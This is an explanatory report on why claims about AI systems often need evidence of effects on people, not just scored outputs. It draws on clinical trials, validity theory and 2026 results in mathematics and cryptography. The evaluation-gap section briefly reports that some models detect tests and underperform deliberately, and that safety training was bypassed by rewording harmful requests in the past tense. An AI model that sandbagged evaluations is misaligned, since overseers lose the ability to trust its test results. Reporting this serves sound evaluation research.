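# When Claims About AI Need Outcome Evidence Rather Than Task Evidence

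## Outputs, outcomes and what lies between them

The evidence that can settle a claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on what the claim is about. Some claims concern what a system produces, such as an answer, a proof or a piece of software. Others concern what happens to people once the system is in use. Evidence about a system's outputs is usually quicker and cheaper to collect, and developers and researchers often cite it in support of claims about people.

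In July 2026 Fable, a model from Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The counterexample is an explicit formula, and a brief calculation confirms it, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. A reader can therefore check on paper the claim that the model found a counterexample, without knowing anything about the model or the people who used it.

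The other claim is "this model improves patient care". *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, on diagnosis and treatment during a visit. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, and all those who answered a survey said it had improved the care they delivered. These findings are encouraging, but nobody can tell from them, or from reading the tool's advice, whether patients did better as a result. A clinician may ignore good advice, and a patient whose clinician follows it might have recovered anyway. Checking the claim requires finding out how the patients fared and how they would have fared without the tool.

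### From task evidence to outcome evidence

Researchers can measure several things between a model's answer and a patient's recovery, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder. Task evidence is the bottom rung. It comes from scoring what an AI system produces on set tasks, without measuring effects on people. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme, provide task evidence. For a tool like AI Consult, a tester might give the model 500 written cases and count the correct diagnoses.

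The next level is assisted performance, which is how well people do a task while using an AI system. Here, clinicians work through the written cases with the model available, and the score measures their joint performance. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of research that compares people using AI with a control group. "Uplift" is how much better people do with an AI system than with the comparator, which is whatever they would use or do without it. Uplift can be zero or negative.

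A process measure describes how people did their work, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, rather than how that work affected the person they served. The error rates at Penda Health are process measures. They come from real visits, with hurried clinicians and incomplete information, but they describe the clinician's conduct and not the patient's health. Outcome evidence, the top rung, shows what happened to people because somebody used a system, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

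The levels of evidence from outputs to outcomes measure different things, and no level is inherently better than another. A careful benchmark can be more useful than a careless study of patients, and it is the right evidence for a claim about a model's answers.

AI researchers also use the word "outcome" in a different sense. Developers train some models with outcome-based rewards, which depend on whether the model's final answer is correct, regardless of the steps that led to it. In this report, a correct final answer is an output, and the rate at which a model produces correct answers is task evidence.

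### Older ladders from medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem long before AI, first when judging doctors and hospitals. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 1966; reprinted in *The Milbank Quarterly*, 2005) distinguished three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care: equipment, facilities, and the qualifications and organisation of staff. Process is the care itself, including whether the clinician took a full history, ordered suitable tests and had good grounds for the treatment. Outcome is recovery, restored function or survival. The Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), the foundation behind the journal, credits this scheme with guiding generations of health researchers.

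An AI model fits most naturally under structure, as a piece of equipment, and its score on a medical exam is much like a doctor's qualifications. Assessors who look at structure assume that good care will follow from good staff and equipment. Donabedian objected that the link from structure to process or outcome "is often not well established".

Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care but said they had to be used carefully. Many things besides care affect outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad one does not show where the care went wrong. Choosing which outcome to measure also takes judgement. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in one position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle. Donabedian thought process measures could be more relevant than outcomes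 for judging whether clinicians practise medicine properly. Process and outcome are not sharply separate, either. Donabedian described an "unbroken chain" in which each end is a means to a further end.

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sets out a more detailed scale, with six levels, for evaluating scans and X-rays. Level 1 is the technical quality of the image, and level 2 is how accurately someone reads it. Level 3 is whether the information changes the referring doctor's thinking about the diagnosis, and level 4 is whether it changes the plan for managing the patient. Level 5 is the effect on the patient's outcome, and level 6 is the balance of costs and benefits to society.

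Their central claim is that success at each lower level is necessary for success higher up but does not guarantee it. For example, a radiologist may misread a sharp image, and an accurate reading may only confirm what the doctor already knew. A new diagnosis does not change the treatment if it calls for the same drug as the old one, and a new treatment may not improve the patient's health.

The match between these schemes and the ladder for AI is loose, but close enough to be useful:

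| Rung | What a researcher measures, for a clinical AI tool | Nearest level in Fryback and Thornbury | Nearest term in Donabedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task evidence | The tool's own answers to set cases | 1 and 2 | Structure |
| Assisted performance | Clinicians' answers to set cases, with the tool | 3 | Process, in a test situation |
| Process measure | Diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in real visits | 3 and 4 | Process |
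| Outcome evidence | Patients' health, compared with care without the tool | 5 | Outcome |

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed the published research on 173 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, and 31% had evidence at level 3 or above. Level 3 includes studies of radiologists reading scans with the software's help, so the share with evidence about patients was probably smaller. Large trials in breast screening appeared after the review's cut-off date, and Antonissen and colleagues regard them as progress that other fields of radiology have mostly yet to match.

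If success at the lower levels is necessary but not sufficient for success at the higher ones, a bad result at a lower level is more informative than a good one. Reiter draws this conclusion for medical AI in *AI for Healthcare*, a blog post of August 2026, saying that benchmarks can screen out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones.

### What a causal effect is

Outcome evidence requires more than a record of outcomes, because many things besides the AI system affect them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for trial designers. Changes in some measures are easy to attribute to the model but matter little to patients, whereas death rates matter a great deal but depend on many other factors.

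Statisticians make the idea of an effect exact by giving each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the person's outcome with the system, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. The causal effect of the system on that person is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose Y is 1 if a patient recovers within two weeks and 0 if not. The effect is 1 for a patient who recovers only with the system, −1 for a patient who recovers only without it, and 0 for a patient whose result would be the same either way.

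Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A chatbot may help patients compared with no advice, but not compared with a telephone line staffed by nurses. Both results can be true because Y(0), the outcome patients would have without the chatbot, differs between the two comparisons.

Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Sometimes a reasonable assumption gets round the problem. We can learn what a light switch does by flicking it on and off, if we assume that the room otherwise stays the same. People who test AI models can often make a similar assumption, because they can put the same question to two models, or to one model twice, and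 start afresh each time. They cannot do this with patients, which is one reason why task evidence is so much easier to gather than outcome evidence.

For people, the usual way out is to estimate an average. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between two averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over a population. The right-hand side matters because researchers can estimate its two parts from different people, some with the system and some without.

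Researchers who measure outcomes have to choose their comparison group carefully. Suppose 100 patients have simple complaints, and 90 of them would recover with or without an AI tool. Another 100 have difficult complaints, and 60 of them would recover with the tool but only 50 without it. Using the tool for all 200 patients would raise the recovery rate from 70% to 75%. But if clinicians use it only for the difficult cases, 60% of patients treated with the tool recover, compared with 90% of the rest. The tool then looks harmful because it was used on the patients who were less likely to recover.

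A randomised controlled trial (RCT) removes this distortion by randomly assigning people or groups to have the system or not. If a coin toss decides, each group gets about half of the simple cases and half of the difficult ones, and the recovery rates come out near 75% and 70%. Random assignment also balances, on average, the factors that researchers didn't measure. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, states the general principle that randomisation makes the groups exchangeable by giving them similar distributions of potential outcomes, so each group's average can be used to estimate what would have happened if everyone had been assigned to that group.

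The result is an average for the population the participants came from. It does not show which individuals benefited, and there can be an average gain even when some people were harmed.

### Odds ratios and confidence intervals

Trials of AI in medicine often report their results as odds ratios with confidence intervals. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of AI Consult, is an example. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

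The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds of failure were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with the tool and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. But the trial's headline figure was an odds ratio of 0.77, adjusted for the clinic and the clinician each patient saw. This adjustment can matter when patients are unevenly spread. At one clinic, for example, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician who had the tool.

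An odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks when events are rare, but it makes the change in risk look larger than it is when they are common. In the same trial, the odds ratio for an appropriate treatment plan, a process measure, was 1.71. If half of all plans were appropriate without the tool, that ratio would mean 63% were appropriate with it, or about a quarter more.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In practice, readers take the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For treatment failure, the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, that is, from a 45% cut in the odds to an 8% rise. Since this range includes 1, which means no difference, the trial neither established that the tool made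 a difference to patients nor ruled out a worthwhile benefit. For treatment plans, the interval ran from 1.25 to 2.34, which leaves little doubt that the plans got better. Intervals account only for chance, so even a narrow one can mislead if the comparison was biased or the outcome was badly chosen.

### The evaluation gap

Much of what the public learns about a new AI model comes from tests its developer ran before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

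A model's benchmark scores may not predict how it behaves in use, for several reasons. A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. A model can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Finally, no set of tests can cover every future use. For example, people have got round a model's safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

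Tests in tidy conditions tend to overstate how useful a system will be. They can also understate how dangerous it will be, because some models can tell a test from real use and, in experiments, have performed below their ability when tested.

Two different problems share the name. One is that a test can misjudge the model's behaviour, which better tests can reduce. The study of warm models exposed a problem of this kind by scoring outputs. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. Even in real use, unsafe responses are outputs, and counting them does not show how many patients were harmed.

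The other problem is that the test doesn't include people, and harder questions won't change that. Bengio and colleagues report that a model's accuracy on its own is not a reliable predictor of how well people perform with it, so the model that scores higher on a benchmark may not be the better one to give a clinician. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In another study in their review, software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so the 19% figure may not hold for newer tools. The mismatch between the programmers' beliefs and the measured results is a reason for caution about the clinicians' unanimous praise for AI Consult.

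## How to tell which evidence a claim needs

Two deployments of an AI system could receive the same inputs and return the same outputs, while the people who read those outputs respond differently. If a claim could be true in one deployment and false in the other, the outputs alone are not enough to tell whether it is true.

Suppose two clinics, Northside and Southside, use the same diagnostic tool on identical cases. Clinicians at Northside read its advice, follow it when it is sound and overrule it when it is not. Clinicians at Southside are too busy to open it. The claim that the tool names the right diagnosis in 90% of these cases is either true at both clinics or false at both. But the claim that the tool reduces treatment failures could be true at Northside and false at Southside. Because the advice is identical, rereading it would not show where the tool reduces failures. In this test,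 people's responses include what they would do without the system, because its effect is the difference between outcomes with it and without it.

This two-deployments test is a rule of thumb, not an established method, but it rests on a more general point, made in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026). If two accounts agree on everything observable but disagree about the matter in question, no procedure that uses only those observations can reliably pick the true one, and more observations of the same kind do not help. A benchmark of 50,000 cases is therefore no better than one of 500 at showing whether clinicians act on the answers.

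The test identifies claims that need evidence about people, but other claims may still need more evidence than the model's outputs. For example, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer doesn't depend on how users react. But two models could write the same explanation after quite different computations, so checking the claim requires experiments on the model as well as reading its text.

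### Turning a vague claim into an estimand

The test is hard to apply to "improves decisions" because it is unclear what would make the claim true. Rewriting the claim as an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, solves this problem, and clinical trials show how to do it. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) lists the five attributes of an estimand in the international guideline: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events such as patients stopping the drug early, and the summary figure for the whole population.

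*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts this scheme to tests of AI models. In this version, evaluators specify the population of cases, how they collect and clean the data, the metric, and how they combine scores. If they leave one of these open, the ranking of two models can reverse. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama scores higher overall if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the mix, and Mistral does if they make up less.

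Another of their examples compares two models that predict Californian house prices, with typical errors of $74,000 and about $200,000. A standard method for estimating a model's error from its training data picked the worse model in 75% of simulated runs. The training samples lacked some unusual districts, for which the worse model made absurd predictions. Both examples concern only outputs, so an estimand is useful even where task evidence is enough.

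Claims about people also need a comparator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks for the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any characteristics that narrow the estimate to a subgroup. For most claims about AI it is enough to fix the system, population, comparator, outcome and time period. "The assistant improves decisions" might then become:

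> Giving nurses on a regional telephone advice line access to version 3 of the assistant, rather than the written protocol alone, raises the percentage of callers they send to the right level of care over the first six months, as judged by two doctors who review the calls.

Y is 1 if a call ends with the right referral and 0 otherwise. The estimand is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and the claim is that it is above zero. Y is a process measure, so a claim that callers end up healthier would need a different outcome, such as emergency admissions within a week. The assistant could do well on referrals without changing admissions.

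The word "access" also matters, because the guidelines distinguish the effect of offering an AI system, which includes people who never open it, from the effect on those who use it. If 40% of nurses use the assistant, and it raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points but has no effect on the rest, the effect of offering it is 4 points. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a standard experiment estimates the effect of assigning people to a type of conversation, which is often not what researchers want to know. In its main example, the assignment combines a civil or uncivil opening message with a set of rules for the AI's replies.

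"Reduces harm" leaves even more open, including whose harm, what kind and how to count it. For a bank's chatbot, a usable version might be "the new release reduces the number of customers per 1,000 who miss a debt repayment within six months, compared with the old release." Counting per customer rather than per conversation can change the conclusion. Suppose the old release led to harm in 10 of every 10,000 conversations and the new one in 8, but customers talk to the new one twice as often. Harm per conversation has fallen by 20%, but harm per customer has risen by 60%.

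Some measures with "harm" in their name do not count actual harms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates answers from 1 to 7 by how likely they are to harm a particular user, with 7 for advice such as telling someone with no income to take on major debt. Considering the user's circumstances makes the rating more informative than judging the answer on its own. But the rating is the same whether the user borrows the money or ignores the advice, so it is task evidence.

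### Ten common claims

The table applies the test to ten claims, taking each in its narrowest ordinary sense. The silent step is an assumption that the claim depends on but its usual evidence does not cover.

| Claim | Could it differ between the two deployments? | Silent step | Least evidence that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves theorems | No | The statement proved is the one people meant | Task evidence: a checked proof, and a check of the statement |
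| Passes software tests | No | The program was not written merely to satisfy those tests | Task evidence: the same tests, plus some the model has not seen |
| Refuses harmful requests | No | The test requests resemble those that people will send | Task evidence: refusal rates on reworded requests and new kinds of attack |
| Is less sycophantic (tells users what they want to hear less often) | No | Short test prompts stand for real conversations | Task evidence: answers to the same question from users with opposite opinions, including in long conversations |
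| Explains its reasoning | No | The explanation matches what produced the answer | Task evidence, plus experiments that alter the model or its input |
| Helps users understand | Yes | People read the explanation and take it in | Outcome evidence: a test of users' own understanding afterwards, against a comparator |
| Saves time | Yes | Checking and correcting do not use up the time saved | Assisted performance: timed work to the same standard, with and without the system |
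| Improves decisions | Yes | People accept good advice and reject bad advice | Assisted performance against a comparator; outcome evidence if the claim promises better results |
| Reduces harm | Yes | Safer answers change what people do | Outcome evidence, or task evidence with sound bridging evidence |
| Raises the risk of misuse | Yes | Someone with harmful aims could do more with the system than without it | Uplift over a comparator such as web search, plus evidence about who would try and what else would stop them |

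A claim marked "no" in the table can still be hard to establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however the request is worded. Testing for rare failures also takes many trials. On that paper's assumptions, evidence that shifts belief towards safety by a factor of two takes 138 trials when the harm rate is 1 in 100, and 138,629 when it is 1 in 100,000. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends limiting safety claims to what a benchmark has been shown to measure. A high refusal rate supports the claim that a model refuses requests like those tested, but it is not enough to show that the model is safe.

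The claim that an AI system "explains its reasoning" needs only task evidence, but the claim that it "helps users understand" needs outcome evidence, because an explanation can be accurate and go unread. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that only 10–28% of people check the sources an AI system links to. In the paper's own experiment, people could open the evidence next to the AI's answer. When they did, they relied less on the AI's advice and felt more confident in their decisions. People who choose to open evidence may differ from those who don't, so this comparison does not show that the evidence caused the difference. It does show that users' behaviour can vary in ways that can't be seen in the text of an answer.

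*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that organisations with only abstract test results may presume productivity gains. This mistake is easy to make with software because a program's tests are so easy to run, but those tests don't measure whether the programmer finished sooner. The experienced programmers who worked 19% more slowly with AI had access to tools that could write working code.

### Supporting each inference separately

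Specialists in educational testing have long dealt with unstated steps of this kind. Their main tool is argument-based validity, which Kane (2013) set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. On this approach, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not of the test itself. The person who proposes that interpretation or use has to state the assumptions behind it and support them.

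Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four inferences in Kane's framework. These can be applied to an AI tool that gets 90% on a set of written medical cases. Scoring assumes that the marks capture the quality of the answers. Generalisation assumes that the tool would do about as well on other cases of the same sort. Extrapolation assumes that it would do as well with real patients. The last inference, from performance to a decision, assumes that this performance is a good enough reason to install the tool. A lot of evidence for one inference does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

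Cook and Hatala give a medical example of a chain that fails at its last step. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but when they wrote, doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening. False alarms led to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it found often did not improve patients' outcomes. The test remained useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Evidence often supports a modest use but not a more ambitious one. For example, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* concludes that scores from a checklist for setting up a surgical robot are good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

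Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the approach to AI benchmarks. They write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of additional assumptions and I is the conclusion. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

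ImageNet is a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When researchers rebuilt the dataset by the original method, models did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this and similar results on other image collections that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to a model's error rate elsewhere but a fairly good guide to which model is better. A ranking is enough for tracking progress in the field, but not for an engineer who needs to know how often a product will fail.

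Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a sound interpretation of a score does not justify using it for a decision. The decision needs further support. Following Kane, they ask whether the rule for acting on the score reflects what people stand to gain or lose, whether it is fair to different groups, and whether it has bad effects on the wider system. A benchmark's accuracy figures don't contain the evidence to answer these questions.

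### When separate studies do not join up

Developers, universities and customers often produce evidence about an AI system separately, and someone combines it later. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a chain of inference built from sound studies can still be unsound. Before joining two studies, an evaluator should check that the first study's finding matches the second's starting point in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

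Reynolds gives an invented example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that finds its own texts. These findings don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measures omissions. If the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search for omissions, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings are true.

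Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two leading products.

Combining studies can also give a wrong answer even when they match in all five respects. Suppose a low-scoring system produces 40 defective drafts in 100 and a high-scoring one produces 10. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. At that rate, they would miss four from the low-scoring system and one from the high-scoring system. But the high-scoring system's mistakes may be harder to spot. If reviewers catch 38 of the 40 and only 7 of the 10, they miss two from the low-scoring system and three from the high-scoring one, which reverses the ranking.

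In Reynolds's notation, B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final work:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. The average catch rate comes from P(Z | D), which leaves out the benchmark score B. That rate is a safe substitute if, once the state of the draft is known, B does not help further in predicting whether review will succeed.

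A local study can make the chain unnecessary, which Reynolds calls "replacement." A law firm that samples its own requests and counts the errors in its reviewed memos has direct evidence about its own work, whether or not the benchmark predicted the result. The study does not confirm the benchmark's wider relevance, and its findings may not hold for a new version of the product or a different type of request. The full procedure is demanding and includes a 13-part declaration, but Reynolds allows lighter checks for narrower claims.

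### Assumptions that benchmarks cannot test

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler scheme for healthcare, dividing the assumptions behind a benchmark into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversations, such as whether test questions resemble those that patients type, and researchers can check them with conversation data. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, or whether a convenient measure tracks the result that matters. Improving the benchmark cannot remove outcome assumptions, because testing them requires data from outside the conversation.

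Raman and colleagues tried to measure task assumptions and outcome assumptions in an Oxford study of chatbot users. Models working alone identified 95% of conditions, while people using them identified 34%. Replacing doctors' wording with patients' wording lowered the models' score to 83%, and then moving from single questions to conversations lowered it further to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute this 31-point drop to task assumptions and the remaining 30-point gap between the models and their users to outcome assumptions.

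The even split is a rough guide because it comes from one study and the 30 points are a remainder, which may include other differences between the tests and the trial. The final measure was whether people named the right condition. That is assisted performance, so the calculation leaves out the further gap between naming a condition and getting better.

To make such assumptions visible, Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a BenchmarkCard with each benchmark. The card records who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the test allows a conversation, whether the AI's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. A hospital would then mark which of these hold in its setting. It would test the doubtful task assumptions on a sample of real conversations, and run behavioural studies or trials for the most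 important outcome assumptions that existing research does not cover. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions.

### Is every claim about effects in the end?

One objection is that people care about outputs only because of their effects. Programmers want working code because somebody will use it, so on this view even "passes software tests" is implicitly a claim about outcomes.

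The evidence a claim needs depends on what it asserts, not on why people care about it. The claim that a program passes its tests can be true even if nobody ever runs the program again. The claim that it will save a hospital money is a separate one, and only that claim needs evidence from the hospital. Cizek makes a similar distinction in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead agree with Kane that a full validity analysis includes the consequences of use. The disagreement is partly about what "validity" should cover, and on either view, support for a score's meaning does not by itself justify its use.

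The objection has more force when people will take a narrowly worded claim to mean something broader. A company could advertise to patients that its model "scores 95% on medical questions", knowing that many will take this as a promise of better care. The company should then have evidence that the model improves care. Reynolds also warns that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes, and recommends settling on the claim before seeing the results.

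A claim about outcomes does not always need a new outcome study. Mukundan and colleagues discuss AI systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They consider detection well supported but say that using these systems to guide referral needs further validation. If a clinic replaces the specialist who reads the photographs and changes nothing else, it may not need its own trial. It has bridging evidence if the system flags the same patients as the specialist did and earlier trials have shown that treating those patients saves their sight. This evidence is weaker if the system also flags milder cases that the trials left out, or if patients are less willing to attend after an automated referral.

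Similarly, Raman and colleagues argue that if patients nearly always follow a system's recommendations, the quality of those recommendations may be enough to judge the system. A clinic can sometimes get patients to follow them that consistently, for instance by sending reminders. Good bridging evidence has to show more than a correlation between an early measure and a later one, and even a plausible link can fail. In one study Raman and colleagues cite, health workers preferred the notes they wrote with an AI model's help and reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, but became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

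## What inspecting outputs can settle

Task evidence can settle a claim that is only about a system's output if there is an agreed way to check that output. There were several clear cases in mathematics and cryptography in 2026. These cases differ in how the output is checked and how much effort that takes.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are very close together to different places. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

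The map that Fable found takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the three points with school arithmetic and the determinant with some calculus. Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes on his blog, What's new, that more than a thousand coefficients had to cancel at once, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

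The conjecture covered every such map, so decades without a counterexample had not proved it, and a single counterexample refuted it in three or more dimensions.

### A proof checked by computer

Some counterexamples are too large to write down. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube's diameter is three. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that the diameter is never more than some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Kalai ran a public collaboration on the problem in 2010 that did not settle it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof.

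People can check the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by checking the proof that the polytopes it describes exist, but nobody will check it by counting edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by a computer because there are so many steps. The disproof passed Lean, a widely used program for checking such proofs, and Huiberts accepted it on that basis without reading the argument.

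Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends further tests when AI has written the code. The post discusses several hundred mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the post's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. In one case, the paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper.

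A checked proof also does not settle practical questions. The Hirsch problem matters to computer scientists because the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner along a polytope's edges. But Huiberts considers the problem's practical relevance limited, because real software uses tricks that this description leaves out.

### A working attack on a cipher

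HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the model Claude Mythos Preview developed with one researcher. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

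The attack is a program, so a sceptic can check it by creating a new key and seeing whether the program recovers it. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, this check takes a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme. Attacking larger keys remains impractical, so the evidence for those is the mathematical analysis.

Anthropic published a second attack at the same time, on the widely used cipher AES. It applies to a simplified version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and it is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. It would still take about 2^89 operations, so nobody can run it. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Both claims are about an output, but this one takes weeks of expert work to check, while the first takes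 hours.

Neither attack affected systems in use, since HAWK was only a candidate and the other attack does not break full AES.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are a less obvious case, because real events decide who wins. Entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

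(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If entrants submit their forecasts before the events, they cannot look up the answers. A contest with enough questions is therefore good evidence that one system forecasts such events more accurately than another, or than people do.

In a forecasting contest, though, events are used to check the forecasts and are not caused by them. Every entrant would get the same score even if nobody had read the predictions. By the two-deployments test, accuracy is therefore a claim about outputs, unlike the claim that forecasts help people decide.

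A forecaster with a better score can be a worse guide to action. Suppose a town floods on 10 days out of 100. Evacuating for a day costs a fifth as much as being caught by a flood, so the town evacuates whenever the forecast is above 20%. Forecaster A predicts a 15% chance of flooding every day. Forecaster B predicts 70% on 30 days, including all ten flood days, and 0% on the rest. A has the better Brier score, 0.093 against 0.107 (lower is better). But if the town follows A, it never evacuates and is caught ten times. If it follows B, it evacuates 30 times, which costs as much as being caught six times.

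A forecast's score can also be misleading when people act on it. If a health agency reads that an outbreak is 80% likely and prevents it, the forecast scores worse even though it was useful.

### "Can", "how often" and "cannot"

One verified success proves that a system can do something. Failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because each covers only the prompts, tools and time that the testers used. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, for example, the model gave up, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas and rejected its suggestion of an easier target, it found the improved attack within about a week.

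A success does not show how often a system succeeds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems out of about 4,000 that it had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. These results show that it can solve open problems, but a mathematician deciding whether to try it on a new one needs the 6% success rate, which nobody could calculate from the published proofs alone.

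### How much a clean safety test shows

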